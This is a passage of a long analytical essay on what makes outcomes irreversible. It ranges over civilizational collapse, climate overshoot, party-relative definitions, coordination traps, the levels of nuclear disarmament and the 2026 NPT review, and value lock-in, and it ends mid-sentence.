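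Ord's argument works better for metals than for fuels. Mining iron or copper moves it from the ground into cities, where survivors can find it in a purer form than ore. Burning coal destroys it as a fuel, and new coal takes millions of years to form. Abandoned mines help only if they still contain coal that people can dig with simple tools. Charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal, though nobody has yet industrialized a whole country that way. Phosphate rock, which farmers need for fertilizer, is also hard to recover, because farming spreads it thinly over fields and much of it washes into the sea.

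Delay in rebuilding has mixed effects. After several thousand years, forests and topsoil would have recovered and much of the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air, but steel would have rusted and most books would have rotted. Survivors who begin rebuilding early could therefore make the best use of our scrap and libraries, but they would be working on land that is still damaged. Knowledge is also the easiest thing to preserve, because people can make any number of copies from one surviving textbook. The durability of knowledge also makes nuclear disarmament easier to reverse.

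Ord gives no separate figure for recovery, but he puts the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. That figure covers both extinction and collapse without recovery. If the chance of an all-out nuclear war were 5 percent (an invented number), his estimate would imply about a 98 percent chance that humanity would avoid both outcomes after such a war. Optimists and pessimists about recovery disagree mostly about fuel, and no one can test their claims by experiment.

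### Outcomes that destroy the means of repair

Some outcomes are harder to reverse than others of the same size because they destroy the tools that people would have used to reverse them. Collapse can do this by killing engineers and scattering their equipment, and extinction does it completely.

"Present means" should refer to the means people would have just after a civilizational outcome, even if they had many more just before it. Engineers today could rebuild a ruined steelworks within a few years, so its loss is reversible by today's means. If every steelworks were in ruins and the engineers were dead, those means would no longer exist.

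Overshoot has a milder form of this problem. Forests absorb carbon dioxide, but drought, fire and pests could turn them into net emitters during a long overshoot, according to a summary of the UNEP report in Caixin Global's *UN Warns Climate Overshoot Could Divert Funds From Energy Transition* (2026). Schleussner and colleagues warn that high peak warming could also destroy ecosystems that people would have used to adapt, leaving fewer options even after temperatures fall.

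Caixin Global reports that ending deforestation immediately and replanting as much as possible for a century would cool the world by only about 0.1 °C, so forests were never a large part of the remedy. Thawing permafrost and warming peat also release greenhouse gases, but Schleussner and colleagues estimate that this adds only about 0.02 °C by 2300 for each century of overshoot. If these estimates are right, the damage makes repair harder but not impossible. But the simple models behind such estimates may miss abrupt changes, such as the sudden death of large forests.

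Damage to the means of repair is more dangerous when disasters repeat. Pols and Romijn observe that a harm that weakens a community's ability to recover makes the next harm more likely to weaken it further. If a civilization has a 90 percent chance of recovering from each collapse, it has a 59 percent chance of recovering from five in a row. If each collapse also uses up resources, so that each chance of recovery is a fifth lower than the one before, the chance of recovering from all five falls to about 6 percent, even though the chance of recovering from the first is still 90 percent. This is a reason to leave some easily mined coal in the ground even if one recovery seems nearly certain without it.

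### Whether to count future inventions

Anyone who ignores future inventions will classify too many losses as irreversible. The scholar of 1755 would have had to consider every unopened scroll permanently unreadable, and might have seen no reason to keep them. Similarly, a government that considered only existing tools might spend heavily to prevent damage that its successors could repair cheaply.

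Counting on inventions has the opposite danger, that almost any damage can look temporary. Schleussner and colleagues argue that presenting overshoot as another route to a similar climate is misleading, since the return may fail and the world would be different afterward even if it succeeded. Nuclear power is an older example. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, notes that after more than six decades of nuclear energy, no acceptable final solution was in place for its most radioactive waste. That waste remains dangerous for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on how the fuel is processed.

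Both mistakes come from treating an uncertain invention as if its probability were 0 or 1. Suppose it costs 100 to prevent a loss, 40 to repair it later with a new invention, and 1,000 to live with it unrepaired. If *q* is the chance that the invention arrives in time, waiting costs 40*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than the cost of prevention only if *q* is above about 94 percent. If the unrepaired loss would cost only 200, the threshold falls to about 63 percent. So the larger the unrepaired loss, the more likely the invention must be before it is reasonable to rely on it.

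The probability also depends on what people do in the meantime. Schleussner and colleagues want governments to cut emissions quickly and build the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, in case warming is worse than expected. They warn that if nobody plans for removal, the technology may not be ready when people need it. Bergen considers a technology reversible only if people can both stop its further spread and undo its bad effects. Removing carbon while emissions keep growing would fail the first condition, and ending emissions without removing any carbon would leave much of the second unmet.

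Some repairs also need constant upkeep. Farmers can store carbon in soil cheaply, but it escapes if they or their successors change how they farm. *The Value of Reversible Carbon Storage in a Zero-Emissions World* models a patchwork of such projects on American farmland, with new ones replacing those that lapse. The modeled cooling in 2100 ranges from 22 to 195 millionths of a degree, depending partly on how well people maintain the patchwork. No one can guarantee stable institutions for that long, so the paper concludes that more durable storage, such as deep underground, must eventually replace these projects.

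## Who could undo it, and whether they would

Most repairs, like storing carbon in farm soil, require people who are able and willing to use the tools. Whether a change is reversible can therefore depend on who would have to reverse it. Pols and Romijn describe land in Tanzania that the government leased to foreign investors for 99 years. The country will probably outlive the leases, so it may get the land back. The smallholders who farmed it have no power to cancel a lease and will be dead before the leases end, so the change may be irreversible for them.

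### Irreversible for whom

For this reason, Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a party. A change is irreversible for a party X if it meets three conditions:

- It is reasonable to expect the effects to last for X's lifetime or longer.
- X lacks the capacities and resources to undo the effects, and cannot acquire them.
- The effects either destroy something that X has reason to think nothing can replace, or create something that X has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

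The condition about duration works best for individuals, because villages and nations have no natural lifespan. If a Tanzanian village lasts another 300 years, a lease that is irreversible for every farmer in it is reversible for the village. Humanity's lifetime can also depend on the outcome. A world regime that rules for 50 years and then starts a war that kills everyone lasts for the rest of humanity's lifetime, but one that rules for 500 years and then falls does not.

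The condition about capacities covers both technology and power over other people. Pols and Romijn give the example of an anti-gay law. The government can repeal it, but the gay and transgender people it harms cannot, so for them it is irreversible. They add that policymakers should treat any law without an expiry date as permanent when they assess its effects, even though a later government might repeal it. But minorities have sometimes won repeal by persuading others. If persuasion counts as a way to "acquire" the capacity, such a law may be reversible for the minority. The example suggests a narrower reading, in which a party has a capacity only if it can exercise it without anyone else's consent.

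The condition about replacement lets people value things differently, provided that X has a reason. An investor, a laborer who gets a job on the new plantation and a family evicted from its ancestral home may judge the same lease differently. Pols and Romijn call an irreversible change an irreversible harm for a party that has reason to consider at least one of its effects harmful, even if the other effects are welcome. They made this definition broad on purpose, to identify changes that need a closer look rather than to forbid them.

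They also distinguish universal from local irreversibility. A change is universally irreversible if it could not meaningfully be reversed "even if all of humanity were to attempt it". It is locally irreversible if some smaller group cannot reverse it but humanity could. A forest tribe can't undo large-scale deforestation, for instance, but a coordinated international effort might.

The test for universal irreversibility supposes that everyone tries. That makes a large difference in some of the five test cases:

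| Case | If all of humanity tried to undo it | If only those who wanted to undo it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left to try | Nobody is left to try |
| Collapse | Depends on fuel, knowledge and time | Much the same, since most survivors would want to recover |
| Enforced tyranny | Over as soon as the rulers resign | About a 1 percent chance per century |
| Contented world | Easy | Hardly anyone tries |
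| Abolition of slavery | Easy, since governments could change the law | Almost impossible for the few who want slavery back |

So the tyranny is only locally irreversible, although "locally" covers nearly everyone on Earth. That is a strange label for one of the worst outcomes people can imagine, and it raises the question of whether a definition should consider people's willingness to undo an outcome.

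### Could if they tried

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about political reform. A critic who calls world peace infeasible may mean that people can't achieve it or merely that they won't. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), treat feasibility as a relation between an agent, an action, an outcome and a context. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule some outcomes out entirely. Soft constraints, such as a country's economy, culture and institutions, only make an outcome harder to reach. Among outcomes that no hard constraint rules out, the more feasible one is the one that the agent is more likely to bring about if the agent tries. In symbols, the degree of feasibility is

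Pr(outcome | the agent tries).

This number does not depend on how likely the agent is to try. Estlund defends a similar view of ability in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011). On his account, people are able to do something if they would tend to succeed when they tried and didn't give up. A man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside may be too selfish ever to stop, but he is able to stop, and his selfishness does not excuse him.

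The same reasoning is attractive for irreversibility. Without it, a government could make damage it caused count as irreversible by refusing to repair it, and a firmer refusal would give it a stronger excuse.

However, a high chance of success for people who try doesn't prove that trying helps. If a regime has a 30 percent chance of collapsing by itself within fifty years, and a 31 percent chance if its subjects resist, their resistance adds only one percentage point. *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"* (Southwood and Wiens, 2016) makes the related point that an outcome can come about by a fluke, which doesn't show that anyone had the power to produce it. The paper is answering reformers who argue that today's ambitious proposals may be feasible because the abolition of slavery also once seemed infeasible and yet happened. The same point applies to reversing an outcome. If a regime falls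 because its dictator chokes to death, that doesn't show that its subjects could have brought it down.

It is also unclear what "trying" means for a large group. Eight billion people can't decide to try the way one person can, because they have no shared way of making decisions. Assuming that they all try may mean assuming that they have already solved their hardest problem, which is coordination.

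### What happens if everyone acts well

Greaves rejects a stronger version of this idea, which defines potential by assuming that humanity follows the best possible course, because it doesn't count permanent dictatorships as catastrophes. If everyone acted well, the rulers would resign. The definition would still count an asteroid that killed everyone as a catastrophe after it struck, because the dead can't follow any course of action.

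Greaves's argument and Estlund's answer different questions, so they don't really conflict. Estlund asks what people can rightly demand of one another, and a ruler who could resign can't claim to be unable to. Greaves asks which events are worth preventing, and to answer that we have to take the ruler's refusal into account like any other fact.

This suggests that an outcome can be irreversible for a party because other people are unwilling to reverse it, but never because the party itself is unwilling. Under this rule, the tyranny is reversible for the rulers but probably not for their subjects. The rule fits Pols and Romijn's definition, but it can't be applied to humanity as a whole, because there are no other people. Anyone who says that humanity has suffered an irreversible loss under the tyranny has to divide humanity into those who would end it and those who wouldn't. The rule also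 assumes that the party's wishes stay the same, and they may change.

### Three obstacles

In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts permanent dystopias by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants the world to be as it is, but people can't coordinate to change it. Competition might, for example, force every company or country to adopt practices that all of them dislike. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the arrangement and imposes it on everyone else. (Ord's remaining type, the desired dystopia, is one that most people want.)

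These types involve three different obstacles to reversal. In an undesired dystopia, people fail to coordinate. In an enforced one, the subjects who want to end it lack the power, and the rulers are unwilling. The last two usually occur together but need different remedies. Foreign allies could give the subjects more power, while an amnesty could change the minds of rulers who cling to office because they fear prison.

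People may also be wrong about which obstacle they face. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms. Its members reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes, but the regime has powerful AI that makes it permanent, and only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else may keep hoping for as long as humanity lasts. Conversely, subjects who could overthrow a weak regime by acting together may each believe that they are alone in hating it.

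### A system that nobody wants

A small game shows how people can be stuck in a situation that all of them would like to leave. Ten governors run the world under a harsh law that every one of them dislikes. The law requires them to punish any governor who stops enforcing it. If all ten stop on the same day, the law is finished. If even one continues, the law survives and anyone who stopped is ruined. The payoffs for each governor are:

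| | All nine others stop | At least one other continues |
|---|---|---|
| This governor stops | 3 | 0 |
| This governor continues | 2 | 2 |

All ten governors prefer 3 to 2, so they would all like the law to end. But a governor who stops enforcing it while the others continue gets 0 instead of 2. Universal enforcement is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no governor can do better by changing course alone. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, and a better one, but the governors cannot safely get there one at a time.

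A governor gains by stopping only if the chance that all nine others will stop is above two thirds. If each of the others stops with probability *q*, independently of the rest, this means

*q*⁹ > 2/3, so *q* > 0.956.

A law with no supporters can survive if the governors doubt one another even a little. With ten governors, each must be about 96 percent sure of each of the others before the law can be undone. With 100 governors, each must be 99.6 percent sure.

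Now suppose the governors circulate a pledge to stop on May 1, which takes effect only if all ten sign. If signing itself has no downside, a governor can't lose by signing and may gain. The law can then end within a week, even though nobody has changed their mind or invented anything.

The pledge is less useful if signing is risky. Suppose signing carries an expected loss of 0.1 for each signer, perhaps because an informer might see the list. Signing is worthwhile if the chance that all nine others sign is above 10 percent, which requires each of them to sign with a probability of about 77 percent. If surveillance raises the expected loss to 0.9, the required probability rises to about 99 percent. The pledge is then harder to rely on than stopping without one, even though the governors still want the same thing and together have the power to get it.

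Whether the law is irreversible depends on what we assume the party can do. One governor acting alone can't end it. If all ten governors follow the best joint plan, as the formula for reachability assumes, they are certain to end it in one step. For a forecast, both answers are misleading unless we know whether the governors can talk safely, so it makes sense to list trusted ways of communicating among the party's means, along with its tools and money.

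The problem gets harder if a governor who continues alone can take over everyone else's territory, and so receives 4 instead of 2 when the other nine stop. Each governor would still rather have everyone stop than have everyone continue, but would most like to be the only one who continues. A promise is no longer enough, and the governors need a way to catch and punish cheats. States that consider giving up nuclear weapons also worry about cheating, because a country that secretly kept ten bombs in a disarmed world could have a great advantage.

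### Making disarmament hard to undo

Irreversibility is the goal in nuclear disarmament. The parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which nearly every state has joined, agreed in 2000 that the principle of irreversibility should apply to disarmament, but they did not define it.

Irreversible nuclear disarmament can't mean that rearmament is impossible, because people will still know how to build the weapons. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the London research group VERTIC, therefore replace the dictionary definition with a scale based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. They take the idea from Sunstein, who argued that what matters about an effect is how much it would cost to reverse. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also considers intent. He describes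 irreversibility in terms of both a state's capacity to rearm, which includes its materials, expertise and infrastructure, and its intent to do so. He considers total irreversibility an ideal that states can approach but never reach.

If we ignore accidents, the two parts combine as

Pr(rearms) = Pr(tries) × Pr(succeeds | tries).

Two countries can be equally likely to rearm for very different reasons. Suppose one has kept its bomb factories and would have a 90 percent chance of success if it tried to rearm, but has only a 2 percent chance of trying in the next ten years. The other has no nuclear industry and would have only a 6 percent chance of success, but hostile neighbors give it a 30 percent chance of trying. Each has a 1.8 percent chance of rearming. If a new government then raises the chance of trying to 50 percent in each country, the chance of rearming rises to 45 percent in the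 first and 3 percent in the second. Cliff and colleagues make the same point without numbers, saying that if new leadership or a grave threat changes a country's attitude, the main barriers left are technical and financial.

The scale has five levels, each including the measures in the levels before it. A "pit" is the hollow core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a warhead.

| Level | What the state does |
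|---|---|
| 1 | Takes its warheads apart and stops making nuclear material for weapons |
| 2 | Destroys the pits |
| 3 | Destroys its stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and accepts monitoring of all nuclear facilities |
| 4 | Eliminates all plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, including civilian ones |
| 5 | Eliminates every nuclear facility, including power reactors |

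A state that has only moved its warheads from missiles into storage has not reached level 1, and could put them back within hours or days. Some simple measures can make rearmament much slower. Cliff and colleagues describe a proposal by the nuclear policy researcher Matthew Bunn to push steel wire through a small tube into each pit until a tangle fills it, so that the warhead can't explode. To repair it, technicians would have to take the warhead apart, cut the pit open, remove the wire and remake the pit. In principle, a country could disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks.

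### How long rearmament would take

In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) divide disarmament into nine steps. They rate how much each step contributes to irreversibility and, for most steps, estimate how long reversal would take. They use "rearmament" to mean producing at least ten weapons, unless they say otherwise.

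| Step | Contribution to irreversibility | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads and disable delivery systems | Limited | Fairly easy, though slower on a large scale |
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | Technically easy |
| Destroy pits | Moderate | Years, or months to a year if a pit factory still works |
| Stop producing pits | Moderate | Months or years for 10 to 100 pits |
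| Destroy or disable pit factories | Significant | Several years |
| Convert weapons material into unusable forms | Significant | At least two to five extra years |
| Destroy military plants and reactors that make such material | Significant | About five extra years, or less with a large civilian industry |
| Stop funding weapons design laboratories | Significant | No estimate |
| Destroy all enrichment and plutonium extraction plants, including civilian ones | Significant | Five to ten extra years, perhaps longer, for a few dozen weapons |

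These times can't be added up, since a determined government would work on several steps at once. They also depend on how hard it tries. Mayhew and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project produced the first nuclear weapons in about four years, starting with almost no nuclear infrastructure or knowledge. That is less than their estimate for a modern state that has destroyed all its enrichment and extraction plants. The comparison isn't exact, because the wartime project made only a few bombs and had enormous resources. But it shows that "could if they tried" is incomplete unless it specifies the level of effort, since a routine government program may take years longer than an all-out national one.

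The ability to rearm also fades if nobody maintains it. Ritchie describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs that needs constant upkeep. A government that stops production can restart it fairly easily while the parts of this network survive, but once they decay, it has to reinvent much of what it lost. Some of the skill is tacit, meaning workers learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. Cliff and colleagues give the example of the machinists who shape warhead components. If a generation of them died without training successors, later workers would have to rediscover the craft.

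Ritchie finds the beginnings of such a decline in the United States after the Cold War. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, military officers had less reason to specialize in them, and the laboratories lost experienced staff. Nobody had decided to disarm, and the government eventually acted to stop the decline. It was reversible only because officials noticed it and still wanted the weapons.

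Former weapons scientists can slow this loss of knowledge or spread what they know. After South Africa ended its nuclear program, 16 former weapons experts threatened to sell sensitive information. According to Mayhew and colleagues, they later admitted they had been bluffing to get better retirement terms.

### Whether states would want to rearm

The estimates above leave out political, legal and moral barriers, which Mayhew and colleagues think may matter as much as the technical ones or more, but are harder to express in years. Ritchie considers stigma the strongest of these barriers. He says it is hard to imagine the social changes that would let a country like the United Kingdom make slavery, genocide or chemical warfare respectable again, although it is always possible. If nuclear weapons acquired the same stigma, a state might keep the ability to build them and still be very unlikely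 to do so. Slavery is an extreme case, because almost any government could bring it back with a law, and unwillingness is almost the only thing that prevents this.

Willingness can also change quickly, as it did with intermediate-range missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspections ended ten years after the last missile was destroyed. The two sides later failed to settle American accusations that Russia was cheating, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues report that both countries now plan to deploy such missiles again. Both could still make the missiles after destroying them, and their willingness to go without them lasted about three decades.

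Cliff and colleagues warn against confusing inspection with irreversibility. Inspectors can't stop a state from rearming, but they can make it more likely that others will notice in time to respond, which may discourage the attempt. Inspection therefore mainly affects whether a state is willing to rearm, unlike destroying a factory, which mainly affects whether it can.

Mayhew and colleagues also asked governments what would give them confidence that disarmament would last. They held 16 off-the-record interviews and ran an anonymous survey, with input from three of the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers and 14 states without nuclear weapons. That is a small sample, so the answers indicate disagreements rather than measure them:

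- Most states without nuclear weapons did not think a political declaration was enough to show that a disarming country wasn't rebuilding its military nuclear facilities. Two of the nuclear powers strongly agreed with them, and the third thought it was enough.
- For the destruction of weapons-related enrichment and extraction plants, every state without nuclear weapons wanted a legally binding treaty with verification.
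- Almost all the states without nuclear weapons strongly favored turning the informal taboo on using them into an explicit political commitment. All three nuclear powers opposed this.
- To show that nuclear material had left weapons programs for good, states without nuclear weapons preferred monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear powers most often chose verification between the states concerned.

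As one official from a nuclear power remarked, a reversal of national policy could undo any of the measures for removing this material, but some would take much longer to undo than others.

Mayhew and colleagues expect decisions to rearm to be very rare, partly because only North Korea has left the NPT. However, most of the treaty's members never had nuclear weapons. Their record shows that states can go without such weapons for a long time, but it is weaker evidence of whether a great power that had given them up would want them back.

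A disarmed world would also depend on many separate decisions. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and all nine would have to give them up, but a single state could then end disarmament by building new ones. If each of the nine had a 5 percent chance of rearming within fifty years, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 37 percent. Creating an outcome can thus require many more actors than undoing it.

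### Why a way back may help

Some people argue that disarmament should remain reversible. Governments may refuse to give up their weapons if they think they could never get them back. Cliff and colleagues describe a proposal by the writer Jonathan Schell for "weaponless deterrence", under which disarmed states would keep the materials, factories and trained workers needed to rebuild their arsenals at short notice. A state thinking of rearming would know that its rivals could quickly do the same, so it would have little to gain.

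Treaties already contain a milder version of this idea. Mayhew and colleagues discuss what Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams call the "irreversibility paradox". A withdrawal clause makes an agreement easier to reverse, but fewer states may sign without one.

Suppose a strict treaty requires a state to destroy its factories. The state has a 20 percent chance of joining and, if it joins, a 95 percent chance of staying disarmed for fifty years. A looser treaty lets it keep the factories, which raises the chance of joining to 60 percent but lowers the chance of staying disarmed to 70 percent. The chance that the state both joins and stays disarmed is then 42 percent under the looser treaty, compared with 19 percent under the strict one.

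Critics cited by Cliff and colleagues doubt that the chance of staying disarmed would remain so high. The US National Academy of Sciences warned that permitted weapons work would make cheating easier to carry out and harder to detect, and that states might rush to rearm in a crisis. George Perkovich and James Acton add that states may struggle to keep skilled staff ready for a task they hope never to perform, and that one country might destroy another's factories with conventional bombs, ruining the balance on which Schell relies. If these problems cut the chance of staying disarmed from 70 to 30 percent, the looser treaty would have only an 18 percent chance of success, slightly lower than the strict one.

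The two sides therefore disagree more about how states would behave than about what irreversibility means. The objection does show that the most irreversible measure isn't always the most likely to produce a lasting result. A state might also start with reversible steps and destroy its factories later, once it has reason to trust the others.

Governments are not close to testing either approach. The latest conference to review the NPT ended on May 22, 2026 without a final document, the third failure in a row. A final document needs unanimous approval, and the last one dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Negotiators had already weakened the text by dropping a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February, according to Geo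 News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Jiji Press blames the conference's failure on disagreement over disarmament, while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, says it deadlocked over Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still found divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The treaty remains in force, and the parties' 2010 commitment to apply the principle of irreversibility is still the most recent one they have all accepted.

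## Changed values: whether unwanted options are lost options

In the contented world, every alternative is feasible but nobody wants to try one, whereas a state that has disarmed may one day want its weapons back. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the contented world has lost its alternatives.

Ord's "desired dystopia" is the bad version of this world. Since a dystopia, for Ord, is a world "with little or no value", people who want to live in one must be making a mistake, perhaps about a fact. Bostrom imagines an advanced society with plenty of intelligent machinery but no being whose welfare matters. People might bring this about by handing everything over to digital minds that they wrongly believe can feel.

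People may also know all the facts and still fail to care about something that matters. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that mistreated groups have often won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. If a contented world mistreated a group that couldn't speak for itself, it might never hear a complaint.

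In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the best-known example in fiction, the state breeds and conditions people to enjoy their places in society. According to *Do We Want Dystopia?* in The New Atlantis, Huxley foresaw some of our deepest aspirations rather than our fears. If so, people might enter such a world voluntarily.

### Three views of an unwanted option

On the ability view, the contented world has lost nothing:

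1. A party has an option if it would succeed in taking it by trying.
2. A change in what the party wants doesn't alter what would happen if it tried.
3. So a change in wants does not, by itself, remove any options.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a reason to think that people don't lose an option just by ceasing to want it. He had once described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants, but he withdrew that description in *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) because it implied that a slave could become free by ceasing to want anything the master forbade. Berlin decided that freedom depends on which options are open to people, whether or not they want them. By the same reasoning, a free person who stops wanting an option loses no freedom as long as it stays open.

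The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a similar argument in an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Suppose someone can create one of two people and chooses Bob, who loves joy, over Alice, who loves paperclips. Bob then receives a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. His creator knows he will make joy, but Carlsmith argues that Bob is still free to make paperclips, because only his own preference stands in the way. If Bob had come about by chance, with the same brain and surroundings, he would have had the same freedom.

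On the forecast view, the contented world has lost its alternatives in effect:

1. People care whether an option is open because they care about what may happen.
2. The chance that people take an option is the chance that they try, multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try.
3. In the contented world, the chance that they try is close to zero.
4. So the alternatives are closed in the sense that people care about.

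MacAskill takes this side in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He objects to defining lock-in as a state that society can't escape, because this leaves out some of the central cases, in which the people in power may be able to change their views, and then their society, but never do. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that doesn't mention what anyone is able to do. On their account, values become locked in worldwide at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before then, but afterward all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

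Hardly anyone wants slavery back, so the forecast view implies that people have lost that option in the same way that the contented world has lost its alternatives. A defender of the view can accept this awkward consequence, since calling an option lost doesn't imply that anyone should miss it. But the defender then needs another explanation for why the contented world seems more worrying than the abolition of slavery.

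The history view tries to explain the difference by looking at how people came to want what they want:

1. People may stop wanting something because they have considered it and found reasons against it. They may also stop because someone manipulated them or hid the alternative, or because those who wanted it left no descendants who shared the wish.
2. People who consider an option and reject it have had the use of it.
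3. People who never had a fair chance to consider it have not.
4. So an unwanted option is lost only if the wish for it disappeared without such a chance.

Lewis contrasts a bird teaching its young to fly with a poultry-keeper who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. He thinks a teacher differs from a poultry-keeper because the teacher obeys the same objective moral law that he passes on. Carlsmith thinks people can draw the distinction even if no such law exists. They can ask whether a person consented to the influence, understood it and was free to refuse, and what method was used. Carlsmith would let others try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons.

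Worlds that differ only in their past are a problem for the history view. Suppose two contented worlds have the same laws and libraries, and people with the same brains. In one, contentment came from centuries of debate, and in the other from a propaganda campaign that ended long ago and left no trace. People in both worlds can do the same things and are equally likely to do them, so it is hard to see how one world could have an option that the other lacks. History seems more relevant to whether we should take people's contentment as evidence that they live well.

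### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning that a person's wants adjust to what is possible without the person noticing. Oppressed people may talk themselves into accepting their lot without anyone manipulating them, so the absence of propaganda doesn't prove that their contentment is trustworthy.

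Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning and from what he calls character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do. He suggests that adaptation, unlike learning, should reverse when the lost option returns. Someone who prefers the country only because the city is too expensive will move when rents fall, while someone who has lived in both and prefers the country will stay.

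The American Civil War provided a grim example of this test. Hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to Union armies when the armies came close enough to make escape realistic, although defenders of slavery had often claimed that enslaved people were content. Most of those who fled had probably never been content and had only hidden what they wanted. Either way, their response to the reopened option was better evidence of what they wanted than their years of apparent acceptance.

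The test doesn't carry over easily to a civilization. The fox had seen the grapes, but a child born 300 years after the last forest disappeared has never given up a wish to walk in one. Westeren raises this problem for climate change, asking whether it matters if future people are content with less nature only because we forced them to get used to it. We could learn whether people would want a forest by restoring one and seeing if they go there, but not if its species are extinct. So a physical loss can also destroy our means of learning whether people would want what was lost.

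In the contented world the alternatives are still available, which is evidence against sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't have. The evidence is weak if nobody has heard of the alternatives or seen anyone live by them. A better test would be to let one region live differently for a few generations and allow people from elsewhere to visit or move there.

### Decisions that change the chooser

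Some decisions change the person who makes them. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discusses a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. He didn't want his current preferences before the decision and is glad to have them now, but neither fact settles whether he chose well.

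For Ullmann-Margalit, a decision is "big" in the fullest sense if it is irrevocable and transforms the chooser, the chooser knows both of these things, and the rejected alternative casts a shadow over the chooser's later life. She contrasts such decisions with drifting, in which people change just as much through small steps that never feel like a big decision.

Civilizations' values mostly drift gradually. Suppose each generation agrees with its parents on 95 percent of moral questions, and nobody ever returns to an abandoned view. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, people will share only about 36 percent of the original views, even though no generation will have seen its children abandon more than 5 percent of its own. There may also be no one left who remembers the alternatives.

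L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds a problem about knowledge. Paul imagines that you can become a vampire, permanently and painlessly. Your friends have all done it, and they say they love it and that you can't understand what it's like until you try. They may be sincere, but they now have a vampire's tastes. You can't work out how much you would value the new life, because you haven't experienced it and would judge it afterward by different preferences. Paul suggests choosing instead by whether you want to discover what the new life is like.

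That suggestion is more plausible for one person than for a civilization. The man who had a child took the risk for himself and lived with how it changed him, although his child had no say, which is closer to the civilizational case. When a generation transforms its society, most of the people affected haven't been born, so its curiosity seems a poor reason to commit all later generations.

Unlike a person, a civilization can let some of its members try a change first. If 1 percent of people became vampires, the rest still wouldn't know what it felt like, but they could see whether the vampires kept their promises, raised their children well and ever regretted the change. This helps only while the others can still refuse. If the vampires soon controlled the government, starting the experiment would have committed the whole civilization to the change.

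### People who cannot form the old wish

Suppose the founders of the contented world altered their descendants so that none of them can want to live differently. These people can describe other ways of life and understand the arguments for them, but no argument makes them want to change. Their tools and laws would permit any change.

On a simple reading of the ability view, the altered population has lost no options, because they would succeed at living another way if they tried. Keith Lehrer identified the weakness in this reading in *Cans without Ifs* (1968). He imagines refusing a bowl of red candies because he has a pathological aversion to them, which might look to him like drops of blood. Perhaps he would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, so in an ordinary sense he can't take one. The altered population likewise can't choose any other way of life. Carlsmith assumes that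 Bob, by contrast, could decide to make paperclips despite not loving them.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that after highly advanced AI arrives, a dictator would be more likely to rule over people designed to support the regime than over people who secretly hated it. Such a dictator wouldn't need surveillance. People might also alter themselves. A zealot could choose to become so certain of a religion that no evidence would ever change their mind. Some preferences would even be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep having that wish.

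Designing children's values could also remove a source of change without any dictator. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's idea that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way, in which case parents who can choose their children's values might end it. If one person in 10,000 grows up wanting a different society, a population of 8 billion has 800,000 dissenters who can write books and start experiments, but it would have none if parents designed that wish out of every child.

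It is hard to say who has suffered the loss. If the founders change living people's values against their will, those people have an obvious complaint, but if the founders create new people who are content from the start, nobody's mind has changed. Carlsmith notes that influence on future generations is nearly always of the second kind, because it determines which people will exist. He thinks it can still be harmful. A dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself could be a tyrant even though no copy would object. In that case the civilization seems to have suffered the loss, rather than any of its members, because it can no longer correct itself.

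Writing out the steps that lead to a change makes this easier to see. If people try whatever they come to want, the chance that they leave a flawed way of life in a given century is

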